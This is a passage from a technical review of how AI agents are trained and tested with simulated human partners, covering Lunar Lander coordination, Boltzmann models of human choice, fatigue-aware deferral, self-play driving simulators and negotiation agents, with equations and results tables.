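In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (October 2026), Simmons, De Ath and Everson trained agents with partners that have human-like limits. They used Lunar Lander, a video game in which a craft has to land gently between two flags. The agent controls the main engine and its partner the side thrusters. Neither can land the craft alone, so the agent can't learn to do the task without its partner, which some Overcooked agents seem to have done.

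The simulated partners have four kinds of limit:

- They act on what the game looked like 80 to 110 milliseconds earlier.
- Their movements take effect after a further 60 to 80 milliseconds.
- After an action, they need 120 to 150 milliseconds to recover before they can start another.
- They notice a change in speed only when it reaches 7% to 11%, and a change in tilt only when it reaches 4.5% to 8%, with adjustments for slow speeds and for a nearly level craft.

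These ranges cover the partners' average delays, which differ from partner to partner. Each partner's delays also vary from press to press, with an occasional long one, as human reaction times do. A partner doesn't notice small changes until they add up to more than its threshold. For example, a partner with a 10% threshold that last noticed a speed of 1.0 keeps acting on that figure until the true speed rises above 1.1 or falls below 0.9.

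Each partner first learned to fly the whole craft alone under its own limits, with the game's usual goals. The researchers then froze it and let it control only the side thrusters. They reasoned that people do the best they can within their limits, so realistic limits should produce realistic play without any recordings of people playing.

### How closely the partners resemble people

To check this, the researchers asked 20 people from their department and among its colleagues, all new to the game, to play ten games alone. The 45 constrained partners and 45 agents without the limits played the same ten games. The table shows some of the averages.

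| Measure | People | Constrained partners | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Time from tilting to correction | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Time with no engine firing | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Score | 77 | 109 | 286 |

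To compare whole groups of players, the researchers combined 22 such measures into one distance,

$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y)=2E|X-Y|-E|X-X'|-E|Y-Y'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are random players from one group, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random players from the other. The subtracted terms allow for the variation within each group, so the distance is zero only if the groups play alike. People were 4.12 from the constrained partners and 7.41 from the unconstrained agents. Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average, and rarely more than 3.03. The limits therefore made the partners' play much more human, but still distinguishable from that of people.

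Part of the improvement follows directly from the design, because one of the limits, a minimum press of 80 milliseconds, is enough to rule out the unconstrained agents' very short taps. But the constrained partners were also closer to people in the craft's speed and tilt at the end of a game, which no limit controls directly.

The time taken to correct a tilt is harder to explain. The constrained partners averaged 131 milliseconds, less than the shortest combined delay of 140 milliseconds, so they must often have begun correcting before the craft passed the angle at which the measurement starts. They could do so because the threshold for noticing change doesn't apply to rotation speed, which lets a partner predict a tilt before registering it. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge this gap. People took more than twice as long as the constrained partners, so the simulated delays may still be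 too short for beginners.

The constrained partners also varied too little. The standard deviation of players' average scores was 50 for these partners and 211 for people. The researchers noticed that people tended either to land consistently or to crash nearly every time. A pool of similar, moderately good partners may not prepare an agent for either group.

The human sample is also small. Each person played ten games averaging 261 frames, which at 50 frames per second adds up to less than a minute of flying. Everyone flew alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether the partners respond to a teammate as people do. For example, a person can see the main engine's exhaust, but the constrained partners have no direct information about what the agent is doing.

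### Tests with other artificial partners

The researchers compared four ways of producing training partners. Three used pools of 45 partners, so differences between them should reflect the kind of partner rather than the number. One of these, Fictitious Co-Play, saved partners at three stages of 15 training runs. The earliest versions already had a third of their eventual skill, because an untrained partner would crash every time and teach the agent nothing. In another, population training, each of 46 agents trained with the other 45. In the fourth method, joint training, an agent and a single partner took turns learning.

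The researchers trained ten agents with each method and tested them with new partners of all four kinds, for a total of 96,000 games. The table shows the average scores.

| Agent's training partners | With the same kind | With the other three kinds | With all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 203 | 267 | 251 |
| Population | 278 | 243 | 252 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280 | 233 | 244 |
| Joint training | 243 | 223 | 228 |

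Simmons and colleagues emphasise that only agents trained with constrained partners improved when they met other kinds. These agents had the easiest baseline to beat, because constrained partners were the hardest for every agent to play with. That difficulty also explains much of the other agents' decline. The reported averages imply that population-trained agents scored about 268 with Fictitious Co-Play and jointly trained partners, only 10 points below their score with their own kind. Their average with other kinds was 35 points lower mainly because they scored about 193 with constrained partners.

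A fairer comparison uses only partners of kinds that neither method trained with. In that comparison, agents trained with constrained partners did about as well as agents from population training and Fictitious Co-Play, and scored 27.5 points more than agents from joint training. When paired with constrained partners, they scored 21 points more than Fictitious Co-Play agents, although the confidence interval for that lead starts at 0.1. Their lead over population-trained agents could be due to chance. Training with slow, imprecise partners therefore brought a modest benefit with similar partners and no clear loss with faster ones.

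All the reported tests of the trained agents used artificial partners. The researchers have planned a study in which 100 people will play with all four types of agent, partly to test whether cross-play rankings hold with people. No results appear to have been published yet.

### Random slips and steady habits

People in the Lunar Lander pilot favoured one side thruster over the other much more than the constrained partners did. Delays don't produce a preference like this. Nor does the most common model of human inconsistency, Boltzmann choice, in which better actions are more likely but mistakes are always possible. The probability that a person chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ is

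$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the score the person can expect after the action, and $\beta$ sets how reliably they choose well. When $\beta$ is zero, every action is equally likely. If one pot leads to 20 points and another to 18, a person with $\beta=0.5$ picks the better pot 73% of the time, and one with $\beta=2$ picks it 98% of the time.

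Using a single $\beta$ means assuming that a person is equally careful in every situation. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets $\beta$ vary with the situation, which could represent a cook who makes more mistakes in a crowded corner. However, each choice in the same situation is still drawn independently of what the person did last time.

Suppose two pots are equally good and a player chooses between them ten times. If each choice is an independent coin toss, the player picks the same pot all ten times with probability $2\times(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.2%. A person with a fixed habit always does so, and even someone who uses their favourite pot only 90% of the time does so with probability of about 35%.

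Group averages can hide this difference, but a partner who watches one player can detect it. After a player has chosen the left pot nine times, the coin-toss model still gives the right pot a 50% chance, but anyone who allows for habits would expect the left pot again.

### Modelling a whole way of playing

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the Boltzmann idea to whole policies instead of separate actions. The probability that a person follows policy $\pi$ is

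$$p(\pi)\propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward. The formula weights a starting distribution that favours policies with a clear preference in each situation. A simulated person draws one policy and keeps it, so an odd choice now makes the same choice more likely later.

Their example is a person who walks to work by a slightly longer route four days in a row. Ordinary Boltzmann choice still predicts the shortest route on day five, because it treats the first four days as unrelated slips. The Boltzmann Policy Distribution predicts the longer route. It averages over all the policies the person might have, giving more weight to those that fit what they have done:

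$$P(a_t\mid h_t,s_t)=\int \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(\pi\mid h_t)\,d\pi,$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to that point. If half of all cooks use the left pot 90% of the time and the other half use the right pot 90% of the time, one choice of the left pot raises the chance of another from 50% to 82%.

Overcooked has too many possible policies to list, so a neural network approximates the distribution. The network takes the current situation and 1,000 random numbers as input. The random numbers stay the same for a whole game and determine the partner's habits. Training rewards the network for policies that score well and differ from one another. Like GAMMA, this method produces many partners with consistent styles, but it needs only the game's scoring rules, not recorded games.

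Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on the 2019 recordings of human pairs in three kitchens. It predicted each player's next action from what the player had done so far in the game. It did nearly as well as a behavioural clone, while ordinary Boltzmann choice did no better than guessing.

That result exaggerates the difference, because a model can score well by often predicting "do nothing", as some of Yang and colleagues' clones did. Even a version that had no information about the game's goals seemed to do well until the researchers excluded the "do nothing" actions. Ordinary Boltzmann choice then improved, but the Boltzmann Policy Distribution and the clone still predicted better, so the evidence that people have steady habits holds.

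Laidlaw and Dragan also trained agents with partners drawn from the distribution. When paired with a human proxy, these agents consistently outscored agents trained with ordinary Boltzmann partners and came close to those trained with a clone. Memory of the partner's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising because habits should make such memory useful. They suspect that agents with memory are harder to train. The choice of proxy may also explain this, because it was another clone fitted to many people and so had no steady habits to learn.

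Neither test involved people playing with the agents. In a small experiment in *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), ten people each played eight rounds with each of three simulated robots meant to help them with a task. One robot's plan allowed for only a few good human actions. When a person made a mistake and went back to the toolbox to fix it, the robot got stuck repeating itself. Nobody chose it as the most comfortable partner. Six people chose one of the two robots whose plans allowed for more varied human behaviour, and four chose the other.

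### How much people tire

The systematic review *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* found that people who work with robots tire over time, which lowers the team's performance. The clearest measured decline comes from a study of radiologists working without a robot, cited in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). As they read mammograms, the share of cases they correctly recalled for further examination fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row.

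To study fatigue, researchers often tire participants deliberately. *Effect of Cognitive Fatigue, Operator Sex, and Robot Assistance on Task Performance* (Hopko, Khurana and colleagues, 2021) studied people who polished metal with a robot arm. According to Engineering News' *Battling fatigue* (2021), participants first spent an hour on a demanding memory task. Texas A&M Today (2021) reports that more help from the robot improved accuracy and efficiency, but not precision.

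Self-reported tiredness depends on the task. In *The effects of mental fatigue on explicit and implicit contributions*, participants rated their mental fatigue 25 points higher after a demanding task, while those who watched a documentary instead reported no significant rise. In *Lean back or lean in*, people who inspected circuit boards for faults moderately agreed that their effort had dropped over time, whether they worked alone or with a robot. By contrast, participants in *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming* (2024) reported no significant fatigue after managing water tanks and working with a robot.

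### Agents trained with people who tire, in simulation

A few researchers have trained an AI with a simulated person who tires. In *A Learning Based Optimal Human Robot Collaboration with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017), a robot learned to share assembly work with a simulated person who could become less tired while idle. Training penalised the robot for keeping a tired person busy and for leaving a rested person idle.

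The most detailed example is FALCON, the system that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues built. For each image in a series, it decides whether to classify the image itself or pass it to a human expert. The simulated expert improves briefly while warming up, then declines. After the warm-up, their accuracy is

$$w(\rho)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-m)}},$$

where $\rho$ is the number of images the expert has handled, $w_{\text{peak}}$ and $w_{\text{base}}$ are their best and worst accuracy, $m$ is the number of images at the midpoint of the decline, and $k$ sets how steep it is. With one of the paper's example curves and a 200-image session, the expert gets about 95% right after 50 images, 72.5% after 100 and 50% after 150. Every image passed to the expert makes later answers less reliable, so FALCON has a reason to save the expert for cases where help matters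 most.

In tests with simulated experts, FALCON outperformed four methods that assume constant human accuracy. Its accuracy, averaged over different divisions of the work, was 76.2 with experts who tired at a normal rate, compared with 71.6 for the best of the other methods. It also led by 79.7 to 77.3 with experts who hardly tired, so tracking fatigue probably doesn't account for its whole advantage.

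The researchers also simulated an expert whose accuracy declined as the radiologists' did, and FALCON again did best. No real person worked with the system in any of these tests. The simulated expert never recovers during a session, so its accuracy falls as much after 40 images in a row as after 40 spread out with long breaks.

FALCON can reduce its expert's workload by doing more itself, but an agent in Overcooked or Lunar Lander has to coordinate with a person who keeps acting. That person's fatigue might show up as slower reactions, missed signals or less willingness to step aside. No published agent for a real-time cooperative game appears to have trained with partners who tire, so there is no direct test of whether such training would help people.

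### Why short sessions reveal little about fatigue

The Overcooked studies were not designed to measure fatigue. The table gives approximate playing times, excluding practice games and questionnaires, for several of them and for the planned Lunar Lander study.

| Study | Games per person | Playing time |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, 2019 | 5 | 5 minutes |
| COLE, 2023 | 10 | 10 minutes |
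| NestRL, 2026 | 20 | Under 14 minutes |
| Strouse and colleagues, 2021 | 20 | 20 minutes |
| Kang and colleagues, 2026 | 35 | 35 minutes |
| Lunar Lander, planned | 120 | 20 minutes |

Participants had little chance to tire in the COLE study, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. The whole experiment took each of the 130 students only 15 to 20 minutes. A questionnaire after every one-minute game gave them a break from playing, and the chance of a bonus in each kitchen gave them a reason to keep trying. As in the 2019 study, everyone played the kitchens in the same order, so any effect of fatigue is mixed with the effects of differences between kitchens.

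These studies could not detect a decline that begins after an hour of play, and they could easily miss a small one that begins sooner. When the person slows down slightly, a team that delivers five soups in a game loses either a fifth of its score or nothing, so a 5% slowdown would be visible only in averages over many games. Practice could also offset the slowdown. Many of the studies varied the order of the agents, which keeps fatigue from consistently favouring one of them, but a single average per agent doesn't show which agent works best with someone who is tired.

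The planned Lunar Lander study comes closer, because people will fly 20 games alone at the start and another 20 at the end. A drop in performance would probably be due to fatigue, but an improvement wouldn't rule fatigue out, because practice may have outweighed it. People can also rest between games whenever they like, which could reduce fatigue.

### Whether slow partners can stand in for tired ones

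An agent may not need to train with partners who tire. In a single short game, a tired person may look much like a rested person who is naturally slower, in which case a pool that includes slow partners would already prepare the agent for both. The constrained Lunar Lander partners could provide this variety, but their combined average delays differ by at most 50 milliseconds. Occasional long delays are also equally common in all of them, so the pool contains no partner whose attention lapses unusually often.

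An agent can't learn to prevent fatigue by training with partners that are simply slow. To learn that doing more of the work now will keep a person alert later, it needs a partner whose condition depends on what has already happened, as the expert's does in FALCON. The agent also has to remember earlier games, because a person who tires over an hour changes very little within any one-minute game.

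Researchers could test both possibilities by training three agents that differ only in their training partners. The first would train with partners whose delays stay the same, the second with partners whose fixed delays cover a wider range, and the third with partners whose delays and lapses increase over a long series of games and decrease during breaks. People would then play with each agent for two hours on separate days, and half of them would take regular breaks. If the second agent did as well as the third in the final half hour, training with slow partners would be an adequate substitute for training with tired ones.

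## Simulated traffic and human drivers

Drivers have their own destinations, but they rely on shared conventions to keep out of each other's way. Researchers train and test driving agents among simulated cars that follow a formula, replay recorded human drives, or are controlled by self-play agents.

### A formula for following another car

The best-known rule-based driver is the Intelligent Driver Model. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce the traffic jams they saw in data from German motorways. A car's acceleration is

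$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the driver's desired speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$ the speed at which that gap is closing. The maximum acceleration is $a$, and $b$ is a comfortable braking rate. The driver wants a gap of $s^*$, which is the sum of a minimum distance $s_0$, the distance the car covers in time $T$, and an extra margin when the car is catching up.

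Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind another car at the same speed, and its driver would like to do 30 m/s. With $T=1.5$ s, $s_0=2$ m and $a=1$ m/s², the desired gap is $2+20\times1.5=32$ m, and the acceleration is

$$\dot v=1-\left(\frac{20}{30}\right)^4-\left(\frac{32}{40}\right)^2\approx1-0.20-0.64=0.16\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

The following car has slightly more room than its driver wants, so it speeds up gently. If the car ahead holds its speed, the follower settles about 36 m behind it. If the car ahead were travelling at only 15 m/s, and comfortable braking were 1.5 m/s², the desired gap would rise to 73 m and the follower would brake at about 2.5 m/s².

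The formula leaves out a lot of what affects human driving:

- It has no reaction time. The car responds at once to any change in the gap.
- It has no randomness, so the same situation always produces the same response.
- It depends only on the car directly ahead. A car about to merge, or brake lights further up the road, make no difference.
- It covers a single lane, with no lane changes and no rules about who goes first at a junction.
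- It has no memory. A driver whom somebody has just cut off drives exactly like one who has had a quiet journey.
- It contains nothing about who or what is driving the car ahead.

Treiber and colleagues also designed the rule so that cars don't run into the car in front. An agent that shares the road only with these cars gets little practice with drivers who are looking at their phones.

People don't keep to one time gap either. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, fitted the formula to 487 stretches of close following by 56 people in a driving simulator. At a typical motorway speed, the fitted gaps ranged from 1.0 to 2.4 seconds among the middle 80% of drivers. Stable differences between drivers accounted for only 16% of the variation in the desired time gap. Another 55% was between stretches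 of the same drive, though some of that is estimation error. The simulator in *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) imitates part of this by having rule-based cars sometimes switch between cautious and assertive settings during a drive. But it switches them at random, whereas a person may become assertive because the car ahead is slow.

### Human driving that cannot react

A replayed car moves exactly as a real person drove it, but that person was responding to the traffic on the day of the recording. Once the car under test does anything that the original driver in its place did not do, the replayed cars' movements no longer fit the traffic around them. If the test car stops to let someone cross where the original driver did not, the replayed car behind drives into it.

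Researchers deal with this by separately counting the collisions that were the test car's fault. Cornelisse and colleagues count a collision as the test car's fault only if the other vehicle was in front of it at impact and it was moving towards that vehicle. This rule sensibly excludes collisions where a replayed car hits the test car from behind, but it also excludes those where the test car cuts in so sharply that no human driver behind it could have stopped in time. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that a collision can also count as the test car's fault when a replayed car swerves into its lane and leaves no room to avoid a crash.

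Simulated traffic can also underrate human drivers. The nuPlan val14 benchmark scores driving programs from 0 to 100 in simulated traffic that reacts to them. Wu and colleagues report that recorded human drives, replayed in this traffic, scored 82, while their own trained agent scored 94. The recordings did very well on progress and comfort and lost most of their points on collisions and near-collisions. They could not adjust when the surrounding cars moved differently than on the day of the recording, so the lower score doesn't show that people drive worse than the agent.

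### Self-play with thirty minutes of human driving

Self-play cars avoid this problem because they choose their actions as the situation develops. They can also be very competent. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) tested its agents in 10,000 traffic scenes not used in training. The agents reached their destinations 99.8% of the time, with a collision rate of 0.44%. Two leading models trained to imitate human driving had collisions in 5% to 6% of scenes.

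Self-play can also produce more realistic motorway traffic than the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) trained agents without human demonstrations and compared their paths with those of real vehicles. On two measures of distance from real traffic, the self-play agents were 13% and 20% closer than cars driven by the rule-based model.

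Self-play has the same weakness in driving as in Overcooked and Hanabi. An agent whose only goal is to arrive safely can learn to race through narrow gaps, because the copies of it in the surrounding traffic have learned to expect this. In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data it takes to correct such habits. They used the human-regularised self-play that produced the Hanabi proxies, with a clone fitted to recordings from Waymo, a robotaxi company.

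Thirty minutes of recorded driving (200 nine-second recordings, or 0.04% of the dataset) was enough to make a large difference. The agent got the rest of its experience from about 63 years of simulated driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. In replayed traffic, the clone reached its destination without hitting anything or leaving the road only 37% of the time. It still worked as a guide because the agent learned to drive safely from its own practice and needed the clone only for style.

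The human data made the agent much less hasty. It took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene instead of 3.8. It also kept longer gaps and gave way at junctions. Its position along the route differed from the human driver's by 5.6 m instead of 13.3 m. The table shows how often things went wrong in each test. The difficult scenes are the 200 in which the recorded paths of the test car and other road users crossed most often.

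| Surrounding traffic | What went wrong | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | Any collision | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Replayed road users | Any collision | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Replayed road users | Collision that was the agent's fault | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Replayed road users | Agent left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Replayed road users, difficult scenes | Collision that was the agent's fault | 4.9% | 2.6% |
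| Rule-based cars, difficult scenes | Collision that was the agent's fault | 3.8% | 2.8% |

The main result is the fall in at-fault collisions with replayed traffic, and the remaining collisions were also milder. Without human data, about 50 of 213 at-fault collisions changed the agent's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with about 1 of 62 with human data. However, collisions that were not the agent's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. This increase may come from the test rather than from worse driving, because replayed cars cannot brake and probably hit a more patient car from behind more often. The agent also left the road more often, which is harder to explain this way.

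The human data helped less with rule-based cars. In the difficult scenes, it nearly halved at-fault collisions with replayed traffic but reduced those with rule-based cars by only about a quarter. An agent that used three hours of human data did barely better with rule-based cars (3.6%) than the agent that used none. The benefit was largest when the test traffic came from the same dataset as the human data. Rule-based cars aren't people either, so the benefit might still persist on a real road. No people took part in any of the tests, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results carry over.

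The agent also used human data beyond the thirty minutes of demonstrations. Its training took road layouts and each road user's starting point and destination from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. When it trained with only ten scenes and the same demonstrations, its at-fault collision rate in replayed traffic was 14% instead of 0.7%.

The same study found a drawback to training agents only with replays. Agents trained this way had at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with replayed road users, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. The road users they trained with had never reacted to them. Here, a synthetic partner that reacts appears to be more useful in training than an exact recording of a human, which can't react.

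### What the Waymo benchmark measures

Waymo also runs a public benchmark for the realism of simulated traffic, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. For each test scene, the simulator receives the first 1.1 seconds of a recording and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, for up to 128 road users. The benchmark uses these versions to estimate how probable the recorded outcome was under the simulator. If the real driver slowed down, a simulated driver that slowed down in half of the versions scores higher than one that never did.

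The score combines three groups of features:

$$R=0.20\,K+0.45\,I+0.35\,M.$$

$K$ covers motion, such as speed and acceleration; $I$ covers interaction, such as collisions and distance to other road users; and $M$ covers position on the map, such as whether a car stays on the road. The scores are not percentages of a perfect result. In the 2023 edition, which used a different scoring scheme, the recorded human driving used as a reference scored only 0.722.

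Overlapping teams at the company Applied Intuition developed two recent self-play methods that differ in their use of human driving data. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) gives agents extra reward for actions that are probable under a large model of human driving trained on Waymo recordings, and penalizes them for departing from that model's choices. TerraZero takes only road maps from the recordings and uses no human driving data. The table shows both methods' results under the 2024 rules.

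| Measure | SPACeR | TerraZero |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: overall realism | 0.741 | 0.740 |
| Vehicles: motion | 0.411 | 0.412 |
| Vehicles: interaction | 0.779 | 0.797 |
| Vehicles: map | 0.880 | 0.853 |
| Vehicles: collision rate | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Vehicles: off-road rate | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| Pedestrians and cyclists: overall realism | 0.729 | 0.688 |

For vehicles, the method without human driving data did as well overall and had far fewer collisions. This is some of the best evidence that synthetic practice can produce traffic that looks human. The result for pedestrians and cyclists is less favourable. Perhaps wanting to arrive safely explains much of how people drive but less of how they walk, since pedestrians can stop, turn round or leave the pavement almost anywhere.

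TerraZero still contains a lot of human knowledge. Its designers chose rewards for comfort, speed and staying in the middle of the lane, and added rule-based cars, roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. Its agent also has about 6.7 million parameters, compared with 65,000 for SPACeR's, and trained on 32 graphics processors instead of one. The near tie therefore shows that human driving data are not necessary for this score, but not how much they would help if everything else were equal.

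SPACeR also didn't need a very good model of human driving. When Chang and colleagues replaced the model with a much smaller one that scored 0.636 for realism, the agent they trained with it still scored 0.732. As with the clone in the June 2026 study, practice in reactive traffic made up for many of the model's faults.

### Why a realistic score does not establish realistic reactions

The benchmark rewards similarity to one recorded outcome, which isn't always the same as driving like a person. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and their simulated driver carried straight on. The simulated driver received a low map score, even though it stayed on the road and did nothing odd. Chang and colleagues also point out that sensor errors can make a recorded car appear to hit something or leave the road, and the benchmark then gives higher scores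 to simulated cars that do the same.

A more realistic driving model can also cause more collisions. In the June 2026 study, an imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings scored 0.755 for realism and caused collisions in 1.6% of replayed scenes. The self-play agent, which used half an hour of human data, scored 0.725 and caused collisions in 0.7%.

Even a perfect score would not show that a simulated driver reacts to a new kind of driver as people would. Suppose an automated car stops at an empty junction and waits five seconds before it moves. One simulated driver behind it waits, and another overtakes. If no car in the recordings waits like this, the two simulated drivers can behave identically in every test scene and get the same score, so the benchmark can't show which is more like a person.

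The Waymo recordings probably contain few such cases. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, expert drivers operated the recording vehicles, so the people around those vehicles were responding to human driving. Some may have noticed the sensors and assumed the car was driving itself, but they still saw careful human driving.

Chang and colleagues tried to test reactions more directly by evaluating 38 driving programs in simulated traffic. Each program drove among replayed cars, among cars controlled by a leading imitation model and among SPACeR cars. Scores among SPACeR cars agreed less with scores in replayed traffic than scores among the imitation model's cars did. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that SPACeR cars react more. That is plausible, since a car that reacts should produce different results from a replay. But so would a car that reacted in the wrong way, so the comparison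 also needs a record of what people do in the same situations.

### How people drive near automated vehicles

Chen and colleagues collected such a record for motorway driving. They recruited 63 licensed drivers through emails to university students and had them drive a virtual motorway using a steering wheel, pedals and a headset. Most made four drives of about eight minutes each. The chance that each new vehicle in the surrounding traffic would be an automated truck varied between drives, at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% in random order.

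People spent less time following closely as the number of automated trucks rose, and Chen and colleagues attribute the whole change to which vehicles people were following rather than to greater caution. The share of following time spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% at the lowest level of automated trucks to 18.1% at the highest ($p=.006$ after correction for multiple tests). Time spent behind a truck rose from 8% to 48%, and people kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars at every level. The gaps behind each type of vehicle did not change significantly ($p=.36$ for cars and $p=.49$ for trucks).

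A rough calculation suggests that this explanation is mostly right but may be incomplete. People kept short gaps for 28.3% of the time they spent behind cars and 13.2% of the time they spent behind trucks. If those rates had stayed the same, the change in traffic would have lowered the overall figure from about 27% to 21%, which is about six points of the ten-point drop. The other four points come from slightly longer gaps behind both types of vehicle, which could be chance or a small real change in how people drove.

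The number of automated trucks had no detectable effect on close calls with the vehicle ahead, travel time or how demanding people found the drive. A reserved lane for automated vehicles also had no detectable effect on following distances or travel time. However, the researchers had calculated that they needed 116 drivers to detect a medium-sized effect of the lane, and they had only 63, so they could have missed one.

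The trucks differed from the cars in size as well as in automation, so the longer gaps behind them may have nothing to do with who was driving. Other studies compare automated and human-driven vehicles more directly, and Chen and colleagues summarise three of them. Reddy et al. (2026) found that people in a simulator followed an automated car more closely than a human-driven one. De Zwart et al. (2023) found shorter gaps as the share of automated vehicles rose, and Gouy et al. (2014) found that people left shorter gaps when they drove next to a line of closely spaced automated vehicles. The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size or the number of drivers. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) lists a field experiment in which people followed an automated vehicle significantly differently from a human-driven one and found following it more comfortable.

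These findings may not conflict with the null result. Chen and colleagues suggest that people in their study saw nothing to imitate because the automated trucks kept fairly long gaps and travelled in short groups. If so, people respond to how automated vehicles drive, not just to the fact that they are automated. Simulated drivers would then need to react to how the car under test drives, and cars from different companies might change human driving in different ways.

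Driving simulators are an imperfect substitute for the road. Chen and colleagues recorded 113 close calls, and in 44% of them the simulator logged a contact between vehicles. That is about 50 contacts in roughly 3,000 km, or one every 60 km. Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate of one crash every 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco. People in the simulator were not at risk, and headsets tend to make distances look shorter than they are, which could also explain the long gaps behind trucks. Earlier studies on real roads found instead that people followed trucks and vans more closely than cars.

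People also went slightly faster with each drive and shortened their average gap by 0.13 seconds. Randomising the order kept this from distorting the comparison between traffic levels. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to people getting used to the simulator, but drivers on real roads will have years to get used to automated vehicles. They might learn that these cars always give way, and start pulling out in front of them. A session of about an hour can't show whether that will happen, and none of the simulated road users in these studies learns about a particular kind of car from one drive to the next.

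## Simulated bargainers and people who walk away

Negotiators usually both gain from a deal, but they may compete for the same things within it. An AI negotiator therefore has to push for a good share without driving the other side away. It can learn how far to push only if its training partner walks away when a person would.

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes a negotiation that shows both kinds of interest. A person and an agent had to divide a book, three hats and a ball. The book was worth 10 points to the person, and the other items were worth nothing to them. The agent valued the ball at 5 points, the book at 2 and each hat at 1. Both wanted the book, but the agent would lose only 2 points by giving it up. They agreed that the agent would take the ball and two hats (7 points) and the person would take the book and one hat (10 points). Without a deal,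 both would have scored 0. Neither could see the other's values, so they had to reach this deal by talking.

### A training partner that accepts too much

The items and scoring come from DealOrNoDeal, a set of 5,808 human negotiations that Lewis and colleagues released in 2017. Each player can score at most 10 points. About 80% of the negotiations ended in agreement.

The standard way to train a negotiator on these dialogues starts with behavioural cloning, which fits a network to the recordings so that it writes the messages a person might write. Researchers then make two copies of the network and freeze one as the simulated bargainer. The other copy negotiates with the frozen one thousands of times and uses reinforcement learning to raise its own score.

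Chawla and colleagues argue that an agent never learns to compromise when it trains against a simulated bargainer that tends to agree to almost anything. The simulated bargainer behaves this way because most of the recorded negotiations it learned from ended in a deal. In one example, it gave up a hat worth 7 points to it and accepted two books worth nothing to it. The agent got 8 points and had no reason to ask for less next time. When two copies of the agent negotiated with each other, they repeated their demands until they ran out of turns.

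A small example shows how much an agent's score depends on the partner's willingness to leave. Suppose an agent can make one of three offers, and the partner always accepts the balanced and generous ones. The last two columns give the agent's average score.

| Offer | Agent's points if accepted | Partner leaves 5% of tough offers | Partner leaves 50% of tough offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 8 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
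| Balanced | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Generous | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The tough offer is the best choice with the first partner and the worst with the second. If $p$ is the probability that the partner leaves, the tough offer beats the balanced one only when

$$8(1-p)>6,$$

or when $p$ is below 25%. An agent trained with the first partner will learn to make tough offers and average 7.6 points. A test with another clone of the same recordings would probably give a similar score, so the problem would appear only with people.

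A simulated bargainer can fail to reach a deal as often as people do and still be a poor training partner, because training depends on which offers make the partner leave. About 20% of the recorded negotiations ended without a deal, and people later walked away from the standard agent in 19.8% of their negotiations. The two groups of people may not be comparable, but the match suggests that the overall rate is a poor check on realism.

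### A fairer reward or a tougher partner

Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to reward the agent for fairness, using a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 to explain how people bargain:

$$U=\begin{cases}x-a\,d & \text{if the player is behind,}\\ x-b\,d & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the player's own score and $d$ is the gap between the two players' scores. The number $a$ sets how much the player dislikes being behind, and $b$ how much they dislike being ahead. The selfish agents had $a=b=0$, so only their own points counted. The fair agents had $a=b=0.75$. For them, an 8–2 split in their favour was worth $8-0.75\times6=3.5$, less than the 6 they would get from a 6–6 split.

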